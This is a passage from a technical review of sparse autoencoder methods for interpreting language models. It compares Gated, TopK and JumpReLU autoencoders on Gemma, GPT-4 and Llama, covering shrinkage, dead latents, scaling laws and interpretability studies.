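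*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measures shrinkage with a quantity γ, where 1/γ is the factor by which one should multiply all of an SAE's reconstructions to minimize the squared error. For inputs x and reconstructions x̂, γ equals the average of ‖x̂‖² divided by the average of x̂·x. If an SAE returned exactly 0.8x for every x, γ would be 0.64/0.8, or 0.8. A value of 1 means no systematic bias.

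These are closely matched pairs from the published results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B:

| Site | SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.1% | 1.00 |
| | L1 | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.88 |
| Feed-forward output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.8% | 1.00 |
| | L1 | 56.8 | 87.2% | 0.89 |
| Attention output | Gated | 55.2 | 92.7% | 0.99 |
| | L1 | 97.3 | 92.5% | 0.88 |

The Gated SAEs need roughly half as many active latents for the same loss recovered, which is the paper's main claim. Their γ is close to 1. According to the main text, they have a better trade-off at every site, but an appendix shows one exception among Gemma's residual-stream and feed-forward sites.

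Gao and colleagues' objection to the loss-recovered metric applies here, and the percentages are not comparable between sites. A recovery of 97.1% in the residual stream still leaves Gemma's loss about 0.49 too high, while a recovery of 92.7% at the attention output leaves it 0.002 too high. The NeurIPS version recommends reporting the raw increase in loss instead. The choice of metric doesn't affect comparisons within a site.

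Some of the comparisons at other layers are weak because training went badly. In the residual stream at layer 27, only 1 to 3% of the L1 baselines' latents were still firing, against 29 to 34% for the Gated SAEs. At the attention output of the same layer, some SAEs "recovered" more than 100% of the loss. The SAEs' training text differed from Gemma's own training data, and replacing the attention output with its average improved the model's predictions.

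Part of the gated SAE's advantage may come from removing weak activations. L1-trained SAEs tend to have many latents that fire very weakly, which raise L0 while adding little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that deleting these activations after training might close some of the gap. In the two-token example, discarding everything below 0.5 from the plain ReLU encoder gives exactly the gated row. The paper's main comparison does not include an L1 SAE pruned this way, so "half as many" may overstate the advantage over a well-tuned L1 SAE.

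### Repairing shrinkage after training

Two months before the Gated paper, Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, tried a remedy that took less compute. They trained ordinary SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and corrected the activations afterwards. To make the correction, they inserted one adjustable scaling factor per latent between the encoder and the decoder, froze the encoder, and continued training without the L1 penalty.

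The scaling factors alone reduced the squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Adjusting the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Adjusting the encoder, even just its offsets, made far more latents fire because no penalty remained to keep them inactive.

A scaling factor can't properly correct the error from the L1 penalty, because the penalty subtracts a constant from each activation. With λ = 0.4, that constant is 0.2, so a true value of 1 shrinks to 0.8 and needs multiplying by 1.25, while a true value of 0.3 shrinks to 0.1 and needs multiplying by 3. A single factor per latent can't do both, and it can't restore an activation that the penalty has already pushed to zero. One reader of the post asked why the correction didn't add the constant back instead.

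Wright and Sharkey found that latents that fired more often received larger scaling factors, with a correlation of 0.79 between the factor and the logarithm of the firing frequency. The simple theory does not explain this either, because it predicts that the correction a latent needs does not depend on how often it fires.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a stronger correction on GELU-1L. They froze a trained L1 SAE and learned a scaling factor and an offset for each latent's magnitude, which gave the corrected SAE the same form as a Gated SAE. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. They conclude that most of the gain comes from better encoder and decoder directions. An L1 penalty influences these directions throughout training, and correcting the activations afterward does not change them.

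Another experiment suggests that the decoder contributes only modestly to this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a stronger search algorithm to pick latents from each dictionary. The Gated dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly better than the L1 dictionaries at most sparsity levels. But the best L1 dictionary, from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents, was comparable to the best Gated one, trained with about 20. The Gated encoder also came much closer than the L1 encoder to matching the search algorithm, so much of the improvement probably comes from how the encoder selects latents.

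### A blinded comparison by human raters

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate randomly chosen latents from both kinds of SAE to check whether better reconstruction from fewer latents made the latents harder to understand. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. All the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of interpreting latents. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing the method, layer or site, except that a technical problem forced them to rate Gemma's attention latents separately.

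The rater looked for an explanation of each latent's behavior, especially on the text where it fired most strongly, and then rated whether it was interpretable as no (0), maybe (1) or yes (2). The analysis paired each Gated latent with an L1 latent from the same model, layer and site that the same rater had scored, which removes differences in strictness between raters.

The Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A figure caption in the NeurIPS version labels the same interval 95%. A one-sided test of whether Gated latents are more interpretable gave p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The interval for each individual model included zero.

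These results are decent evidence that gating doesn't make latents noticeably harder to interpret, but they don't establish that it makes them easier to interpret. The average also combines sites with very different results. Gated latents scored 0.40 points higher on feed-forward outputs (90% interval 0.18 to 0.63), 0.05 higher on attention outputs and 0.07 lower on the residual stream. The last two differences are well within the noise, and the feed-forward result needs replication because each site had so few ratings. Interpretability showed no sign of improving on the residual stream, the site that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet.

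The rating question also gave more weight to strong activations, while a threshold changes which weak ones remain. A latent could therefore lose spurious weak activations without its rating in this study improving much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also accept that human interpretability may be only weakly related to whether a latent is useful for explaining or controlling the model.

The post *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* also tests how useful SAEs are, by editing their latents to change a language model's answer. The model must work out which of two people named in a sentence is the recipient of an action. Gated SAEs consistently did better than L1 SAEs. TopK SAEs, added to the comparison in June 2024, beat Gated SAEs in most cases.

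In July 2024, the DeepMind group introduced a new design in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024). It kept the jump but trained its threshold directly, without the auxiliary reconstruction. On Gemma 2 9B, the new SAEs were more faithful than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and human raters again found the latents similarly interpretable. Gated SAEs still had the advantage that fewer of their latents fired on more than a tenth of all tokens.

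## TopK autoencoders scaled to GPT-4

Gated autoencoders still need an L1 penalty to train the gate. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active latents in advance. They trained their largest SAE, which had about 16.8 million latents, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. A revised version of their paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

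The researchers studied GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token in its residual stream. They also studied a series of increasingly large models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4, ending with GPT-4 itself. They took residual-stream activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and from five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models, because they expected these layers to contain many features without being specialized for predicting the next token. Each text passage was only 64 tokens long, which they acknowledge may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

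### Keeping the k largest activations

The TopK autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013 as the k-sparse autoencoder, computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

and minimizes only the reconstruction error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The TopK function keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents (L0), so the loss doesn't need an L1 penalty, which would also shrink the activations that are kept. Researchers can also set L0 directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to train SAEs with several values of λ and see what L0 each one produces.

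This is how TopK with k = 2 treats the two-token example, next to the earlier encoders:

| Encoder | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| Gated, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token, so it can discard an activation of 0.4 on one token and keep one of 0.3 on another. Gao and colleagues note that this is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly k latents are active. They acknowledge that using the same number of latents on every token is probably not ideal, and the later BatchTopK method lets the number vary.

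At a width of 32,768, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0, and about as well as Gated SAEs. Its lead over ReLU grew with width. In GPT-2 small, it also beat the other methods on downstream loss, by more than its reconstruction error would suggest. The ReLU and Gated baselines had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer, so dead latents do not explain these results.

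The absence of shrinkage explains only part of TopK SAEs' advantage over ReLU SAEs. In the adjustment test that revealed shrinkage in ReLU SAEs, TopK activations did not tend to rise. But ReLU SAEs still performed worse than TopK SAEs after the adjustment, much as L1 SAEs corrected for shrinkage had performed worse than Gated SAEs.

### Changing k after training

A user may want more active latents than the SAE had in training. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing k with another value, k′, in a trained SAE. Reconstruction improved as k′ rose to k and slightly beyond, then became substantially worse. The SAE was never trained with those extra latents active, and they describe the result as a kind of overfitting to k.

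Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds the losses for two values of k:

L = L(k) + L(4k)/8

For k = 32, each training step reconstructs the activation once with 32 latents and once with 128, and the second error counts for an eighth as much. This was enough to make reconstruction improve steadily as k′ increased, though results at k itself were slightly worse. A Multi-TopK SAE works equally well with a fixed threshold in place of the TopK function, which lets some tokens activate more latents than others.

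The same experiments support the doubt about the unpruned L1 baselines in the Gated comparison. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then discarding its smaller activations sometimes works better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty.

### Two remedies for dead latents

A latent outside the top k on a given token contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient. If it never reaches the top k, its weights stop changing and it stays dead. In SAEs with about 2 million latents for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

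Two remedies for dead latents already existed. Bricken and colleagues had used *resampling*, which gives dead latents new weights at intervals during training. In January 2024, Anthropic proposed *ghost gradients*, an extra loss term that trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. Ghost gradients were hard to assess. Anthropic's interpretability team later reported on its site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they gave a large improvement on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. The team also discovered a bug that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. By April, the team's published recipe used neither method, because few latents were dying in its runs.

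Gao and colleagues attribute most of their own improvement to two changes. The first is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out responding to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. With independent random weights, a latent would respond to one direction and add a different one, so at first its firing would mostly increase the error. The two matrices can diverge during training, unlike the tied weights of Cunningham and colleagues.

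The second change is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients. It works as follows:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Run the SAE as usual and compute the remaining error, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use the decoder to turn them into an estimate ê of that error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss, multiplied by a small coefficient, typically 1/32.

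AuxK therefore trains the dead latents to represent whatever the live ones miss, so they can start to enter the top k. It adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already calculated.

With both changes, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead. By the same criterion, 35% were dead in the smaller 4-million-latent dictionary for Sonnet, although the subject models and training data differ. Anthropic's April recipe also initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose, which suggests that this initialization alone is not enough to keep dead latents rare at such widths.

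A low share of dead latents shows only that training used the dictionary's capacity. A latent counts as alive if it fires at least once in 10 million tokens, and it may do so without representing anything recognizable. Anthropic did not use AuxK in the trial where TopK beat its L1 method, so AuxK did not cause TopK's advantage at smaller widths.

### Computing 16 million latents

A training step has six large computations: the forward passes through the encoder and decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latent activations and the constant vector b_pre. A simple implementation multiplies full matrices, although nearly all the latent activations are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, or kernels, that skip the zeros. With k = 32, the decoder then adds up only 32 of its columns per token, however many it has.

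The sparse kernels can't shorten the encoder's forward pass, because the SAE has to calculate every pre-activation to find the largest ones. They could therefore make training at most about six times faster. In practice, the encoder accounted for much of the remaining compute, and the pre-activations took up much of the memory. At the largest width, a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size used in most of the experiments, has about 2.2 trillion pre-activations.

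To fit the largest SAE into memory, Gao and colleagues split it into 512 parts of about 32,768 latents each. They selected the strongest latents within each part, then exchanged these candidates between parts to find the top k overall. They estimate that a simple implementation could be ten times slower at the largest scale.

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reduces the encoder's computation by dividing the dictionary among several small TopK SAEs, called experts. A small trained matrix, called the router, assigns each expert a probability for the current activation. Only the most probable expert runs, and its output is multiplied by its probability so that the router receives a gradient. An extra loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts.

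When a dictionary of n latents is divided among N experts, each token uses roughly 2dn/N weights instead of 2dn, where d is the number of values in the activation. With 24,576 latents, d = 768 and 16 experts, this is about 2.4 million weights rather than 37.7 million.

On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. At equal width, they explained slightly less of the variance in the residual stream at layer 8 (98.7% against 98.9%) and considerably less in the feed-forward output (73.3% against 78.2%).

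Mudide and colleagues think the cause is duplication. Only one expert runs at a time, so a feature that appears in the data sent to two experts may need a latent in each. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of decoder directions had a near-duplicate, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but ordinary TopK SAEs had none.

Mudide and colleagues also tested 1,000 random latents by asking a language model to predict from a description whether a latent fires on a given passage. When the two kinds of SAE used equal compute, the results were similar. At equal width, the model correctly identified more of the passages where Switch latents fired, but it also wrongly predicted firing more often. They suspect that duplicated, frequently active latents cause both effects. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) likewise finds that the experts are poorly specialized. Its method runs two or more experts on each token and selects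 the strongest latents from their combined set.

### Error as a function of n and k

Anthropic had looked for the best loss at each compute budget. Gao and colleagues did this too but consider the approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because researchers want the latents, not the reconstructions, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error more easily. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling and measured how it depended on the width n and the number of active latents k. For GPT-4, the normalized reconstruction error followed

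L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

where α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

The first term falls as the SAE gets wider. The second does not depend on n, so it is the error that would remain however many latents one added. For k = 32, ln k is about 3.47, and the formula reduces to

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

At n = 131,072, the first term is 0.22 and the total is 0.42. At 16.8 million latents, the first term is 0.10 and the total is 0.30. A 128-fold increase in width thus removes more than half of the reducible error but less than a third of the total. The same calculation for k = 128 gives lower errors at both widths:

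| k | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 16.8 million latents | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 at the smaller width lowers the predicted error to 0.34. Reaching the same error with k at 32 would take a dictionary nearly 20 times as wide. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

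The values for 16.8 million latents are predictions, because the team lacked the compute to train its largest SAE to convergence and left it out of the fit. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. An SAE 128 times as wide would therefore need about 23 times as many tokens, and about 3,000 times as much compute if compute is proportional to width times tokens. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would get a training signal from fewer and fewer tokens.

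According to the formula, reducing the error further, to 0.25 at k = 32, would take about a billion latents. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, estimates that mapping all of a frontier model's concepts may take billions or trillions of latents.

Within the GPT-4 series, larger subject models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and each increase in width reduced the error less. A width that is adequate for a small model is therefore a poor guide to the width a large one needs.

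### What the remaining error may be

The curves fitted much worse without an irreducible term. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need one, since an arbitrarily wide SAE can reconstruct any activation. They suggest that activations are a mixture of components with varying amounts of structure, and that the least structured may be close to random noise.

They tested the idea by training SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions. The error fell only as n^(−0.04), where n is the SAE's width, compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small's activations. Doubling the width thus reduced the error by about 3% for noise and 16% for real activations. Error from a noise component would shrink so slowly that it could look constant over any practical range of widths. Noise could therefore produce such a remainder, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain that much noise.

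The size of the remainder is also uncertain. In the ICLR version of their paper, Gao and colleagues give a separate formula for error as a function of compute, with a constant term of only 0.09. The formula in n and k does not fall that low for any k in the range they studied, so the 0.20 figure depends heavily on the choice of curve.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied the unexplained error in SAEs for layer 20 of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. It separated the unexplained variance into features missing from the dictionary, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. The errors were highly predictable. Some of the nonlinear error came from the encoder, and SAEs trained on earlier components of the model helped reduce it.

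This makes it doubtful that the whole remainder is a property of the subject model. Gao and colleagues' own adjustment test adds to the doubt, because changing the sizes of the selected activations noticeably improved the reconstruction even in TopK SAEs. The encoder had therefore not found the best values, and a better one could remove some of the error counted as irreducible in the formula.

### Four tests beyond reconstruction

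Low error does not guarantee meaningful latents, so Gao and colleagues also tested the SAEs in other ways. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-2 small.

The first test is whether a dictionary contains features that researchers expect to find. The team assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a product review, the language of a text or a person's occupation. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier, or *probe*, to one latent at a time and recorded the lowest loss. Wider SAEs generally did better, and TopK SAEs generally beat ReLU ones. As k increased, performance improved and then declined. The GPT-4 SAEs also improved on these tasks during training, although the training never used the task labels.

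The probes take little compute, but Gao and colleagues call the results quite noisy and acknowledge that they assumed a good deal about which features are natural when choosing the tasks. The score also depends only on the best latent for each task. A wider dictionary is more likely to include a good one, so its score can improve even if the typical latent is no easier to interpret.

The second test measures the precision of explanations as well as their recall, because of cases like "don't stop". Checking precision with GPT-4 as the predictor would have been very expensive, so the team used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which explains a latent as a set of short token sequences with wildcards. The method trims up to 16 passages that activate the latent, cutting each to the shortest ending that still activates it. It then checks which tokens it can replace without deactivating the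 latent.

At the same width and similar L0, these explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, and over 0.9 times the precision. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings, which is consistent with TopK removing weak activations. Explanations were generally better for wider SAEs and smaller k. But the method captures only simple token patterns, so a latent for an abstract idea can score badly even if a person would understand it. An explanation can also have high recall even if the latent doesn't fire every time its concept appears. Later experiments found that latents in wider TopK SAEs are less sensitive, meaning that they fire less reliably when their concept appears.

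The team then ran GPT-2 small with every latent activation replaced by the value that its explanation predicted. Wider and sparser SAEs gave better results. With the best of them, GPT-2 small predicted text better than a bigram model, which uses only the current token to predict the next one. But the ICLR version by Gao and colleagues shows that the replacement lost most of what the SAE had reconstructed, so the explanations left out most of what the latents contributed.

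The third test measures how many outputs change when one removes a latent. It takes the changes in the scores of all possible tokens, over 16 positions in the text, and computes

(sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes)

The measure equals m if m scores change by the same amount and the others stay the same. Dividing it by the total number of scores gives the effective share of outputs affected. This share was 10 to 14% for latents and about 60% for single numbers in the residual stream. Effects became more concentrated as k increased, until k reached 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activation. At that point many latents fired very often and seemed less interpretable.

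The best k therefore depends on the test. Larger values improved the probe results and concentrated the latents' effects on the output, but made the latents harder to explain with token patterns. Gao and colleagues also calculated explanation scores for 400 random latents from each GPT-2 SAE, but found it hard to identify any trend.

The fourth test uses downstream loss. Replacing GPT-4's activations at only one layer with the output of the 16-million-latent SAE raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE has a loss recovered of 98.2%, but the compute comparison shows that the reconstruction loses a large part of what GPT-4 gained from its training.

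### Random activations in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues found many latents that were easy to recognize. In GPT-2 small, one fired when an unexpected token broke a repeated pattern, and another fired inside nested quotation marks. GPT-4's latents tended to be more complex, and some responded to the same concept in several languages or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. OpenAI also described a latent for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

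These examples do not show what a typical latent is like. The researchers thought that most latents in GPT-2 small were interpretable even on random activations, not just the strongest. But they wrote that a large fraction of the random activations, "especially in GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic." The announcement says that many latents fire with no clear pattern or on unrelated text, and that there is no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

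The case for better latents at larger widths rests mainly on GPT-2 small. On GPT-4, the training recipe still produced few dead latents, predictable error and improving probe scores. However, the GPT-4 results do not include ratings of randomly chosen latents, and the researchers' impression was that interpretability got worse with the larger subject model. They hoped that better techniques, more latents and more training tokens would solve the problem.

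Some latents were hard to interpret even in GPT-2 small. The two that fired most often, on about 40% and 35% of tokens, tracked how late or early a token came in the passage. The ten most frequent latents often included pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, and the less frequent latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect that training failed to find a clean solution, and that one latent was cancelling the other's spurious firings.

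### Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) used TopK to train 256 SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, covering four positions in each of its 32 layers at widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. One of the four positions uses a transcoder, which predicts the feed-forward block's output from its input.

He and colleagues changed the recipe in several ways. Their encoder ranks latents by activation times decoder length, so the decoder columns don't need a fixed length during training. The number of active latents starts at the dimension of the model's activation vector and falls to k = 50 over the first 10% of training, which helps more latents become active early. They did not use AuxK, because dead latents were rarely a problem at these widths. After training, they replaced TopK with a single threshold that lets an average of 50 latents fire.

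On the residual stream, TopK SAEs had an L0 of about 50, compared with about 150 for L1 SAEs, and matched or improved on their reconstruction. To compare interpretability, He and colleagues randomly sampled 128 latents from each type of SAE at each of three layers. GPT-4o described each latent from the 20 examples that activated it most strongly and rated the consistency of the pattern from 1 to 5. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two types, and about 10% of the latents in a manually checked subset were judged uninterpretable.

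That result is much better than what OpenAI described for GPT-4, but the tests are not comparable. He et al. looked only at the strongest activations, where latents usually appear most consistent, while OpenAI's researchers described random activations. The Llama ratings also can't show whether TopK removed meaningless weak activations, where the methods should differ most.

In May 2026, the Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of TopK SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Every layer of every model has two SAEs, for a total of 544, with k set to 50 or 100. Most are 16 times as wide as the residual stream, but some of those for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token, are 64 times as wide.

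The training setup is similar to OpenAI's. *Qwen-Scope* uses an auxiliary loss with the same weight, 1/32, and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all the SAEs. The team also discarded activations with extremely large norms, which often came from the first token of a passage and made training unstable. The collection applies TopK to many more layers and models than OpenAI did, but its widest dictionaries have about 128,000 latents, less than a hundredth of the number in OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE.

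## JumpReLU autoencoders and the Gemma Scope releases

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind let that number vary again. They gave each latent its own learned threshold, as in their earlier Gated SAE, and penalized the number of active latents directly instead of the L1 sum. DeepMind then trained two large public collections of SAEs this way, Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in 2025.

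### Counting the active latents

The encoder applies the same JumpReLU function as a Gated SAE with shared weights, so latent i outputs its pre-activation yᵢ only above its threshold θᵢ. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λL0

where L0 is the number of latents active on the token.

In the two-token example, a threshold of 0.5 for every latent leaves the same activations as in the Gated SAE, but the L0 and L1 penalties on them differ:

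| | Activations | L0 penalty | L1 penalty on the same activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 2λ | 4.2λ |
| Token B | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | λ | 0.9λ |

The L0 penalty is λ per active latent whatever the activation, so the SAE gains nothing by shrinking a 3.0.

The earlier single-latent calculation also gives the best value for such a threshold. For a feature of true strength x, the loss is λ if the latent fires with the correct value and x² if it stays off. Firing gives the lower loss when x² is larger than λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 1 is then reconstructed as 1, and a feature of strength 0.3 as 0. An L1 penalty with the same λ would give 0.875 and 0.175.

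This assumes that the pre-activation equals the feature's true strength. Suppose instead that half the tokens with a pre-activation near 0.5 contain only interference. Firing then lowers the error on the tokens that contain the feature and raises it by the same amount on the rest, so the threshold should be higher. The amount of interference varies between latents, which is a reason to learn a separate threshold for each.

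### Why the threshold has no usable gradient

Like the gate in a Gated SAE, the thresholds are hard to train because a step function has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Raising the thresholds in the example from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing, because none of the ten pre-activations lies between those values. The loss stays constant until a threshold crosses a pre-activation, where it jumps.

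Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by considering the average loss over all text, which does have a slope. Among billions of tokens, some have a pre-activation between 0.50 and 0.51, and raising the threshold switches the latent off on those tokens. They derive the slope of the average loss as

(average of Iᵢ over tokens where yᵢ = θᵢ, minus λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

with Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of its pre-activations at the threshold. The average of Iᵢ is the extra reconstruction error from switching the latent off on those tokens, and λ is the penalty saved. If the extra error is larger, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold. If the saving is larger, the threshold rises.

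### The straight-through estimator

Practically no token lands exactly on a threshold, so training has to estimate the slope from tokens close to it:

1. Run the SAE as usual, with the real jump in place.
2. For each latent, find the tokens in the batch whose pre-activation lies within ε/2 of the threshold.
3. Compute (Iᵢ − λ)/ε for each of these tokens, and count every other token as zero.
4. Average over the whole batch and use the result as the gradient for θᵢ.

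This is a *straight-through estimator*, which keeps a step function in the forward computation but replaces its slope with an artificial one when computing gradients. The shape of the window around the threshold is called the *kernel*, and the window's width ε is called the *bandwidth*. The team used a rectangular kernel, which weights all tokens in the window equally. Triangular and Gaussian kernels gave similar results.

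The choice of bandwidth matters more. In the two-token example, a bandwidth of 0.1 around 0.5 includes none of the ten pre-activations, so the thresholds get no gradient from these tokens. A bandwidth of 0.3 includes one, the 0.4 on token A. A bandwidth of 1 includes six, but one of them is the 0.9 on token B, which is weak evidence about what happens at 0.5.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that if the bandwidth is too small, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE doesn't become sparse. If it is too large, the estimates are steady but biased, and the SAE is sparse but reconstructs less accurately than it could. A bandwidth of 0.001 worked across layers and models once the researchers rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of one.

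The estimator trains only the thresholds. The L0 penalty gives the encoder and decoder weights no gradient, so only the reconstruction loss trains them, as in TopK autoencoders.

### Comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They used activations from the residual stream, the feed-forward output and the attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point training had converged. The Gated and TopK SAEs were strong baselines. The team trained the TopK SAEs with OpenAI's AuxK loss against dead latents, and the Gated SAEs both with the original loss and with a penalty that includes decoder lengths, like Anthropic's.

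At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the subject model's loss less than Gated SAEs, and they matched TopK SAEs or, often, did slightly better. They also need less compute per training step than either, because TopK SAEs partially sort the pre-activations and Gated SAEs run the decoder twice. Few JumpReLU latents died, even without resampling or an auxiliary loss, whereas about 40% died at layer 20 in Gated SAEs trained with the original loss.

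The team calls the method "a mild improvement" on existing ones, which seems fair. All the published results come from one subject model, although preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

### Two interpretability studies

The manual study covered 81 SAEs, one for each combination of three methods, three layers, three sites and three sparsity levels (L0 near 20, 75 and 150). Like the Gated SAE study, it was blind and gave raters the same three answers to choose from. Five raters each judged whether one latent from every SAE was mostly monosemantic, using examples from its whole activation range. This produced 405 ratings, or 135 per method.

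The distributions of answers were similar for all three methods. With 135 ratings per method, though, the 95% margin of error for a share near 50% is about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

The automated study was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model both wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations for the automated interpretability score. JumpReLU latents had a slightly higher mean correlation than Gated ones, but the correlations varied far more within each group than between the group means.

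Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the description, this time without the true activations. This is a weaker test than prediction on new text, because a description that fits only those passages would still score well. The team also scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights. It did markedly worse than the trained SAEs, but its mean correlation was still clearly above zero, so a positive score alone does not show that training found anything.

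### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Anthropic had found dozens of these in a TopK run and judged them largely uninterpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that high-frequency JumpReLU latents also tend to be less interpretable, though this tendency was weaker in sparser SAEs, and the sparsest SAEs had almost no such latents.

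High-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary in every SAE, or fewer than 80 of 131,072 latents. This share understates their role in the reconstruction. Eighty latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would average eight active latents per token, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100.

The two interpretability studies provide almost no evidence about these latents. A random sample of 135 latents would include any of them less than a tenth of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would usually include at most one. The finding that the three methods produce equally interpretable latents holds when latents are sampled uniformly from the dictionary. It might not hold if they were sampled in proportion to how often they fire, which is closer to what a researcher sees when reading the active latents on a given token.

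Gated SAEs had about as many latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs did, and considerably more when L0 was high. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the JumpReLU loss could remove the very frequent latents. But they thought it might also remove JumpReLU's advantage in reconstruction, since Gated SAEs may already reconstruct nearly as well as is possible without such latents.

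### Gemma Scope

In August 2024, DeepMind released JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models so that researchers without DeepMind's computing resources could study them. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 had each covered one layer of a proprietary model. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream of every layer in two open models.

| Subject model | Sites | Widths |
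|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | all three, in all 26 layers | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| | residual stream, selected layers | up to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | all three, in all 42 layers | 16,000 and 131,000 |
| | residual stream, selected layers | up to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | residual stream, 3 layers | 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | residual stream, 3 layers | 16,000 and 131,000 |

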